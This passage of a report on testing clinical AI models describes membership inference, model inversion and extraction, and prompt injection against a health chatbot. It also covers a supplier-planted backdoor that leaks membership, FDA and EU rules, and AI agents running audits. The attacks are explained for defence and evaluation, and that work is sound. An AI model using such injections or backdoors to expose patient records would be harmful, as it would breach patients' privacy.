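| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | Queries, often a very large number |

In a typical inversion attack on an image classifier, the attacker adjusts an artificial image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen category. In face recognition, each category is one person, so the result can be a recognisable portrait. But a pneumonia category covers thousands of patients, so the result would probably look like a generic X-ray.

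"Model inversion" can also mean filling in a missing part of someone's record. The attacker tries each possible value and keeps the one that best fits the model's output and the person's known outcome. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe an earlier attack of this kind that inferred patients' genotypes. They point out that a correct guess isn't necessarily a leak, since an attack that works equally well on people outside the training data relies on a medical pattern the model has learned, not a fact about one patient.

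To extract text, an attacker gives a language model the beginning of a document and checks whether it continues with the original words. To extract a model, they use its answers to build a copy. This can be easy for a simple model. The small risk score worked by hand earlier has four weights and a constant, and

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = constant + weighted sum of the features.

Five well-chosen queries that return unrounded risks give five equations, enough to solve for all five numbers. A neural network has far more parameters, so the attacker can usually only build an approximate copy.

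### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they attended the clinic. This attack, called membership inference, works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

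The attacker can't see how the target would behave if it had never seen a given record, so they build stand-ins called shadow models. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, summarise the method that Shokri and colleagues introduced:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different parts of it.
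2. They query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it didn't, and label the answers "member" or "non-member".
3. They train another program to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
4. They query the target with the person's record and give the answer to that program.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, improved on this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which considers how hard each record is to predict. The attacker compares the target's loss on a record with the losses of shadow models that did and didn't train on it:

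Λ = *p*(loss | record included) / *p*(loss | record left out).

Suppose an unusual ECG has an average loss of 0.2 when a shadow model has trained on it and 1.4 when it hasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases. If the target's loss is 0.3 and the losses follow a normal distribution, Λ is about 43, which is strong evidence that the ECG was in the training data. For an ordinary ECG with averages of 0.2 and 0.25, a loss of 0.2 gives a Λ of about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. Patients with unusual records are therefore the most exposed.

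### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes 10 of every 10,000 people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

A real attack that assumes any record with a low loss was in the training data had a similar problem. When tested on a classifier of small photographs, with equal numbers of members and non-members of the training data, it was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, because some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them.

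Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a membership inference attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, the true-positive rate is the share of training records the attack identifies while mislabeling one in 1,000 other records as training data.

### Results on heart recordings

Chang and colleagues tested the ECG classifier against two kinds of attacker. The first had data from the same source and trained 16 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attacker identified 2.1% of the training recordings, compared with 1.6% for a photograph classifier. The attack's average accuracy on the ECG classifier was 61.3%.

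If the classifier trained on half of the 8,528 recordings, 2.1% of that half is about 90 recordings, and the attack would wrongly flag about four of the others. About 95% of its flags would be correct in this case, where half of the recordings tested are members. If only one in 100 were members, the same error rates would make just 17.5% of the flags correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also finds that precision falls substantially when members are rare and the attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models. The paper still finds LiRA useful for ranking records by risk, although the few records it flags most strongly can change from one run to the next.

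The second attacker already held some of the training recordings, perhaps because they had planted them, but had no similar dataset and didn't know the network's architecture. The attack worked fairly well when they held many of the recordings, but was close to guessing when they held 1%, or about 43 recordings. Chang and colleagues conclude that current membership attacks may not pose a severe risk to ECG models.

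That is reasonable for most outsiders, but less reassuring about a supplier, or a researcher with recordings from the same collection, who could have the first attacker's resources. Either way, the attacker needs a copy of the person's ECG, so they must already know something about that person's medical care.

### What overfitting explains

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Yeom and colleagues proved that this gap always gives an attacker some information. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct. The membership advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is then

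advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy.

For the original ECG network, the attacker's advantage is 98.57 − 85.08 = 13.49 percentage points, and the attacker needs no shadow models. But the false-positive rate is 85.08%, because the attacker labels everyone whose ECG the network classifies correctly as a member of the training set. The theorem proves that an overfitted model leaks membership information on average, but it doesn't prove that anyone can reliably identify a patient.

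The gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't limit what a better attack could learn. Yeom and colleagues show how a malicious supplier could train a model that hardly overfits but gives prearranged answers to secret queries derived from each training record. Anyone with the key and a patient's record could then check whether the patient was in the training data. Yeom and colleagues built image classifiers that did this with very little loss of accuracy. A hospital that compared only training and test accuracy would not detect the problem.

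Even without sabotage, the gap is an unreliable measure of leakage. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared photograph classifiers trained with different kinds of altered images. On one dataset, the correlation between the gap and leakage was 0.71 with an older attack but only 0.22 with LiRA. Yet *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* found that standard measures against overfitting removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing the models' accuracy. Reducing overfitting is still worthwhile, but the developer should measure the leakage afterwards.

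*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) proposes estimating the success of LiRA, a membership inference attack, without training dozens of shadow models. It uses the spread of the model's losses on the training and test data, which developers already have.

Differential privacy provides a guarantee rather than an estimate. The developer adds randomness to training so that replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. (This ε is a privacy limit, not the perturbation budget.) Yeom and colleagues prove that the membership advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, which is 10.5 percentage points when ε = 0.1. Once ε reaches about 0.69, this particular bound is 100 points and no longer limits the advantage.

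### Memorisation in a health-record model

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduces six black-box tests for models that continue a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. The team tried the tests on EHRMamba2, partly because researchers can access its training data, the hospital database MIMIC-IV.

The first test gave the model part of a patient's history and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest of the real history. Longer prompts produced closer matches. The closest matches were mostly short histories filled with routine laboratory results, so a close match didn't necessarily reveal anything sensitive.

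The second test checked whether the model would generate a sensitive diagnosis after all codes directly related to it were removed. The diagnosis counted as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Hidden diagnosis | AUC, demographics only | AUC, 50 codes | Correct predictions, 50 codes | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41.1% |
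| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 57.7% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72.1% |

With demographic details alone, the model made no predictions that met the threshold. With 50 codes, it correctly predicted between 2% and 11% of the hidden diagnoses. (The paper labels the counts as positive predictions, but they match its other figures only if they are the correct ones.)

A correct prediction may come from medical knowledge. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record contained little except a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat this case as a failure that needs investigation. But alcohol causes falls, so even this prediction could reflect a general pattern.

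The fifth test changes identifying details, such as age, to help distinguish memorisation from general knowledge. In the two examples shown, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests general knowledge. A sharp change would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove memorisation, because the risk of many diseases depends on age. A useful further check would be to give the model equally detailed prompts about patients outside its training data. If it guessed their diagnoses just as often, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

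The remaining tests found little evidence of leaks. A program trained to read sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients did no better than chance. A membership attack on 10,000 records found no significant difference between records used in training and those that weren't, although comparing whole groups could miss a few exposed patients. Prompts containing a rare diagnosis produced two worrying results, but in both cases the diagnosis in the prompt, such as dependence on sedatives, already implied the sensitive condition.

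These results are encouraging for one model, but they don't show that other health-record models are safe. They also don't cover models trained on doctors' notes, which can contain names. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a study by Lehman and colleagues in which simple probes failed to extract personal identifiers from a language model trained on medical text, but more advanced attacks might succeed.

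### Can robustness tests prevent breaches?

Chen and Esmaeilzadeh's claim that black-box and white-box tests help prevent data breaches is most plausible for two kinds of test. The first is a test of generalisability. If it shows that a model performs much better on its training data than on test data, and the developer then reduces overfitting, the model may work better and leak less information about its training data.

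Prompt injection tests can also reveal a route to patient records. Testers can add a fictitious patient with an invented, easily recognised detail to a chatbot's document collection, then attack the chatbot from an account that shouldn't have access to that patient. If the detail appears in an answer, the developer can prevent a real exposure by restricting what the chatbot retrieves for each user.

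Most integrity tests don't measure leakage. A classifier could give the right answer under every permitted change to its input and still be noticeably more confident about its training patients than about other patients.

Adversarial training, the usual defence against altered images, can make a model leak more about its training data. Song and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on three image collections. On small photographs in ten categories, adversarial training raised the membership advantage, a measure of how much better than guessing an attacker can identify training images, from 14.9 to 51.3 percentage points. The robustness carried over poorly to new images. The adversarially trained classifier was 96.1% accurate on attacked training images but only 46.6% accurate on attacked new ones. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the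 model still classifies it correctly, which makes it more likely that the image was used in training.

Those two accuracies nearly predict the leakage. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model withstands the alteration has an advantage of 96.1 − 46.6 = 49.5 points, close to the 51.3 that Song and colleagues measured. Developers can test for leakage with little extra work by running their robustness attacks on training images as well as held-out ones, but a hospital without access to the training data can't.

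Later work supports the main finding but not a fixed trade-off. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using LiRA. The table shows accuracy under attack and the share of training images that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also disturbs the network's parameters.

| Training | Accuracy under attack, 10 categories | Members identified | Accuracy under attack, 100 categories | Members identified |
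|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |

Every hardened model leaked more than the ordinary one, although the difference for AWP with ten categories was within the variation between runs. Of the three hardening methods shown, AWP was the most robust and leaked the least, but its accuracy on unaltered images in 100 categories was 54.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training.

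The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that adversarially trained models tend to memorise more of their training examples. *DeMem* (2024) targets the examples at highest risk and reports an 8% reduction in leakage on the ten-category photographs without a loss of robustness. None of these experiments used medical images, so a hospital can't assume the effect would be the same size for its own model.

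Robustness may conflict more directly with protection against model inversion. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied white-box attacks on face recognition. They found that defences against inversion made models more vulnerable to altered images, and that a linear relationship explained 95% of the variation. They argue that this happens because robust models rely on features people can see, which makes the reconstructed faces recognisable. When they trained a network to rely on faint, fragile patterns instead, the share of reconstructions that another program could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%.

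Overfitting doesn't explain these results. Torp and colleagues also trained a network on randomly assigned labels, which it could learn only by memorising. It was 99.6% accurate on its training faces and 0.1% accurate on new ones, but inversion failed. Preventing overfitting might therefore reduce membership inference without reducing inversion.

### Which test would catch which exposure?

A brief search of news reports found no well-documented exposure of patients' data from a health chatbot in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because companies may not notice or announce every exposure. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a $20 million lawsuit over leaked Stanford Hospital records as a reason to audit medical models, but the lawsuit dates from 2011, before models like theirs existed, so no test of a model would have caught the leak.

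OpenAI has announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* A breach of such a chatbot could expose those records. The table lists hypothetical exposures of a health chatbot and a test that could reveal each one.

| Exposure | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can open the database of chat logs | A conventional security test of servers and access settings |
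| A busy server sends one patient's answer to another | A load test in which each simulated patient uses a unique phrase |
| Injected text makes the chatbot disclose a stored record | An injection test with a fictitious patient |
| The model repeats a passage from its training data | An extraction test using the openings of real training documents |
| A former employee still has access to the model's parameters | A review of accounts and download logs |

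The first and last need no access to the model's answers, and no amount of testing with altered scans would find them. The load test would find the second only if testers checked whose answer came back as well as how quickly.

### How a breach helps other attacks

A thief who copies a model's parameters can switch from black-box to white-box attacks, which did far more damage to the hardened photograph classifier that Eykholt and colleagues tested. The thief also no longer needs to send queries that the hospital could limit or detect.

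Stolen patient records can be almost as useful to an attacker. Bortsova and colleagues found that transfer attacks work better when the surrogate is trained on the target's own data. Stolen training records would also help the second attacker in the ECG study look for other patients in the training data.

After a breach, a hospital should stop relying on any black-box result that assumed the stolen material was secret, and ask for new tests in which the attacker has that material. Changing passwords is quick, but replacing a copied model means retraining it, and attackers may still be able to use the old copy as a surrogate for the new one.

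## Combining the tests into a decision before deployment

After testing a model, a hospital has several results in different units, such as an AUC under attack, a share of harmful answers and a waiting time. It must decide whether to release the model, have it fixed or reject it. That decision is easier to defend if the hospital has written down beforehand which results would lead to which outcome.

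### From a threat model to pass marks

No hospital can run every attack, so it should use its threat model to choose which ones to run. Nagaraja and Bahsi start with three goals an attacker might have against a health assistant: changing a patient's care, obtaining records and cutting off access. For each goal, they draw a tree of the routes that lead to it. Each route begins with how the attacker gets in and ends with the attack itself. To obtain records, for example, an attacker might gain access to the chatbot's prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's messages, and then inject text. Many routes pass through the same few points, so those are good places to test and defend first.

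Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. Outside clinics send some of the images, and someone who broke into a clinic's system could alter them. This attacker doesn't have the model's parameters but could train a surrogate model. The table shows some tests the hospital might choose, with invented pass marks and results.

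| Test | Pass mark set in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own patients, no attack | Detects at least 85% of collapsed lungs | 91% | Pass |
| Images altered using several surrogates | Detects at least 80% | 46% | Fail |
| Membership inference, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Identifies at most 1% of training patients | 0.4% | Pass |
| Twice the images of the busiest hour | Returns 99% of results within a minute | 99.6% | Pass |

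The hospital shouldn't release this model yet, however good the other three results are. The supplier could try adversarial training, but the hospital would then have to repeat every test, because the retrained model might be less accurate on ordinary patients or leak more about its training data. Alternatively, the hospital could reject any image without a valid digital signature from the clinic's scanner. The model would be just as fragile, but the attacker would have to get past the signature check, so the tester should try to break that check next.

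If neither repair works, the hospital could use the model only as a second check after a radiologist has read the image, when a collapsed lung that the model misses does less harm. The hospital should refuse the model if a failure could seriously hurt patients and nobody can repair or contain it. But patients with collapsed lungs may wait longer without the model, so the pass marks should take into account how well the hospital does now.

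Setting the pass thresholds in advance stops people from choosing ones the model has already met, but developers can still retry until a model passes. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The test report should therefore list every attempt, and the tester should reserve some test cases for the final attempt.

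### Who tests, and when to test again

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that manufacturers report who ran their penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a product. The report should cover the testers' expertise, their independence from the designers, and the scope, length and methods of the test. If an outside company ran the test, the manufacturer should include that company's original report and its own reasons for leaving any fault unrepaired.

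These details are worth asking for even when the law doesn't require them. Even an independent outside tester can miss the main risk if the supplier chose the scope. A hospital can reduce this problem by directly agreeing on the threat model with the tester.

FDA also recommends testing at regular intervals after release, for example annually, but a yearly test may be too infrequent for a chatbot. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, the document retrieval method and the guardrails among the things that can change after release. Any such change could undo a defence. After a small change, the tester can rerun a fixed set of attacks, which takes little effort. After a change of model or defence, the tester also needs new attacks designed for the new version.

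If another company hosts the model, the hospital's contract should require notice before each update. The manufacturer of a regulated device can agree with FDA in advance on a plan for some updates, including the tests each one must pass. FDA finalised its advice on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

### How many trials are enough?

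If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

which is 1% for 300 trials, about 10% for 30 and 0.1% for 3,000. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with no more than one.

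The same uncertainty applies when some trials fail. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 5% and the chatbot fails 12 of 300 trials, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, so the test hasn't shown that the chatbot's true failure rate is within the limit. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Running 12 scenarios 25 times each produces 300 conversations, but if the chatbot handles one scenario badly, it will probably do so in most of the 25 runs. The results would be weak evidence of how it would handle a thirteenth scenario.

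Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, and can keep trying until one works and then reuse it. Testers can partly allow for this by counting each patient's case as one trial and using every permitted attempt on it. If the model withstands the attack in all 300 such trials, that would suggest the attack succeeds on at most about 1% of similar cases. A better attack could still succeed more often.

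### One score for four tests

Michael Eniolade's Security Posture Score combines four results into a number from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "production", 65 to just below 80 means "conditional", and anything lower means "not recommended". *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* applies the score to six models. Three classify breast tumours from 30 cell measurements, and three predict deaths in intensive care from eight features, such as heart rate and age.

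For the gradient test, the tester trains a logistic regression surrogate on 30% of the training data and uses it to alter 100 cases with one FGSM step. The membership test uses four shadow models. For the boundary walk, the tester starts from 50 correctly classified cases and moves each towards the nearest case of the opposite category in steps of 0.05. Each walk ends when the prediction changes or after 100 steps.

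The fourth result is calibration error. A well-calibrated model is one whose predicted risks match what happens, so about 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the outcome. To measure the error, the tester sorts the predictions into ten bins of equal width and calculates

calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |observed rate − average predicted risk|,

where *n*_b is the number of patients in a bin and *N* is the total. If half the patients are in a bin with a gap of 0.08 and the other half are in one with a gap of 0.02, the error is 0.05.

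The table gives the formulas, with each score limited to between 0 and 1, and the results for a random forest that classifies breast tumours.

| Component | Weight | Component score | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient test | 0.35 | 1 − fall in AUC | 0.521 |
| Membership inference | 0.25 | 1 − 2 × (attack accuracy − 0.5) | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.20 | 1 − 12 × calibration error | 0.399 |
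| Boundary walk | 0.20 | Average number of steps ÷ 100 | 1.000 |

The random forest's total is

100 × (0.35 × 0.521 + 0.25 × 1.000 + 0.20 × 0.399 + 0.20 × 1.000) = 71.2,

so its verdict is "conditional".

### What the score can hide

The random forest had an AUC above 0.99 before the gradient attack. Its component score of 0.521 means the AUC fell by 0.479, to about 0.52, which is almost the same as guessing. The paper describes a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 as scoring near 0, but its formula gives 0.5, so a model that the attack has made useless still gets half the maximum robustness score.

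The weighted average then lets the other components make up for the failure. If they were all perfect, a gradient score of 0.43 would be enough for "production", even though the attack could have cut the AUC from 0.99 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Even a gradient score of zero would give a total of 65, which is rated "conditional". Separate pass marks, like those for the chest X-ray model, would prevent this.

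Calibration matters to patients, but a model can be badly calibrated without anyone attacking it. Including calibration in the total score can make a model that resists attacks poorly look more secure. Among the intensive-care models, the random forest had a gradient score of 0.324, compared with 0.767 for logistic regression. The random forest still had the higher total, 59.6 compared with 55.6, mainly because its better calibration added 15 points. Calibration can also lower the verdict on a model that resists the attacks well. If calibration were removed and the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the most heavily defended intensive-care model's score would rise from 77.7 to 86.0, and its verdict would change from "conditional" to "production".

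The gradient test is also weak because it takes only one step and the surrogate may be a poor match for the target. The two defended models scored perfectly on it, but their training had included FGSM attacks. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a robust model from one for which the surrogate found no useful direction.

The settings also cause problems in the breast-tumour tests, which apply one budget of 0.15 to all 30 unscaled measurements. That is more than the whole range of the average smoothness of the cells' outlines, but negligible for their area, which runs into the hundreds or thousands. The boundary walk covers a distance of at most 5 on the same scales. The random forest's perfect score means that practically every walk ran out of steps, which may only show that the walks were too short.

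The score covers neither availability nor poisoning, so a chatbot that stopped working under light traffic, or an ECG classifier with a backdoor, could still get a good total. The weights come from a companion preprint by Eniolade, which drew on the views of clinical informatics staff, compliance specialists and security researchers. Eniolade describes independent validation as important future work. Until that happens, a hospital would learn more from the four results than from the total.

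### AI agents as auditors

In June 2026, Eniolade tested whether AI agents could run this audit on their own. Each agent received a clinical model, patient data and a written specification that outlined every attack but included no working code. The agent had to write and run the code and submit a report within 40 steps. Three AI models each audited the six clinical models three times.

| Agent | Completed audits | Total cost of 18 runs |
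|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o ended five runs without submitting anything and submitted one empty file. In another run, its four component scores were acceptable, but it combined them into a total of 34.8 instead of 56.8. A hospital can catch this kind of mistake by recalculating the total itself.

The marking accepted any total within 5 points of the correct one. This is generous, because an error of that size could move the model that scored 77.7 from "conditional" to "production". The two successful agents were always within 1 point, but 18 successes in 18 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%, by the calculation used earlier for harmful answers.

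In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited all six models in about 25 minutes, which is good evidence that agents can carry out a known audit quickly. This could help a small hospital without a security specialist, especially if it wants to repeat the same tests after every update.

It is much weaker evidence that agents can find unknown weaknesses. The specification listed the attacks and settings to use, so an agent could earn full marks by reproducing a boundary walk that was too short. The six targets were also simple models of tabular data, and Eniolade notes that the audit would need changes to work on neural networks. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from November 2024 and April 2025, so newer agents would probably do better.

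Eniolade suggests a harder task in which agents receive only the security objectives and choose the attacks themselves. A tester would learn even more by planting a backdoor or a masked gradient in some models, leaving others clean, and telling the agents nothing about either group. The tester could then count the planted faults the agents found and the faults they reported in clean models.

### What US device rules require

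Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for "cyber devices", broadly devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers need plans for handling vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components.

FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance explains how manufacturers can meet these requirements. The current version dates from February 3, 2026 and replaced one from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), FDA issued this version under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

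FDA recommends that manufacturers submit evidence from several kinds of test, including penetration tests, malformed inputs and fuzz testing, which feeds software unexpected data. It also asks for evidence that security controls work under maximum traffic, and an explanation of how the device would withstand attacks that could harm many patients at once. One of its examples is all the bedside monitors on a ward restarting together.

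The list of tests doesn't include gradient attacks or poisoned training data. Fuzz testing is a poor substitute for a gradient attack because its changes to the input aren't calculated. But the list isn't exhaustive, and FDA expects tests to follow from the manufacturer's threat model, so a manufacturer whose threat model includes altered scans should test with altered scans.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more specific advice on AI and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the possible threats. It is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

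Much of the draft is about ordinary performance. FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally collect it at different sites. It also warns that models can learn shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas.

### Chatbots outside the device rules

US device rules apply to software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exceptions. X-ray and ECG classifiers generally count as devices. Many health chatbots don't, for one of three reasons:

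- The maker doesn't intend the chatbot for a medical purpose. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls into this group, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.
- It offers only general wellness advice, for example on sleep or exercise.
- It supports health professionals, who can see the basis for each recommendation and judge it for themselves.

The third exception doesn't cover a chatbot that tells patients which treatment to have. FDA can also choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software that does count as a device. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* suggests two guidance documents from January 2026 may have widened both the exceptions and this discretion.

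The rules have barely been applied to chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA had asked for comments the month before on how it should regulate such devices, but its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets no requirements. Covington (2026) points out that the paper also does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

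The paper raises the idea of assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic clinical use. The reason, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, is that nobody can test every input a chatbot might receive. But doctors' exams don't usually involve secretly altered patient notes, so a chatbot could do well on a similar assessment and still follow injected text. FDA is also considering a role for independent organisations in running the tests and keeping the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

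### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify a perturbation budget or pass mark.

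High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, and AI for emergency triage. A wellness chatbot that is neither would normally fall outside this category. The original timetable applied Article 15 to triage systems from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

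### Should regulators require attack tests?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that most health care AI gets only limited security evaluation and that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness. When the choice is left to suppliers, careful ones will pay for these tests and others won't, and a hospital that sees only held-out accuracy can't tell their models apart.

Monitoring a model after release cannot fully replace testing it beforehand. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before generative AI devices reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could work for frequent errors, but a backdoor causes no errors until someone uses the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy laws make it harder to compare patients' records across hospitals, which could delay the discovery of poisoning.

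One objection to these tests is their cost. Eniolade's agents cost less than $2 a run, but they had a ready-made specification and small models to test. A full audit may need specialists to design new attacks and clinicians to judge the answers, and much of it has to be repeated after major updates. Large suppliers can afford this more easily than small ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is a business group's general argument, and it includes no estimate of what attack tests would cost.

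A compulsory test could also create false confidence. Developers would have a strong reason to train models against the attack used in the test, as happened with the two defended models that scored perfectly against FGSM. Hospital staff who saw a "production" verdict might then pay less attention to what the test left out.

Opponents can also say that the threat is unrealistic. Eykholt and colleagues found little evidence of real attackers using the methods that researchers study, and the best-known attacks on hospitals didn't target AI models. The FDA cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. The money used to test models against gradient attacks might protect more people if hospitals spent it on backups and better login security.

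The objections about cost and realism are strong reasons not to require white-box attacks on every clinical model. They are weaker for a chatbot that reads web pages or can issue prescriptions, because an attacker may need only to publish some text, and testers can test this cheaply. False confidence comes mainly from relying on a fixed test with a single verdict. Regulators could instead require suppliers to disclose their threat model, every attack they tried, the number of attempts and the separate results, and set stricter pass marks where a failure would do more harm. Device rules alone would not cover the general-purpose chatbots that many people already ask for medical advice.
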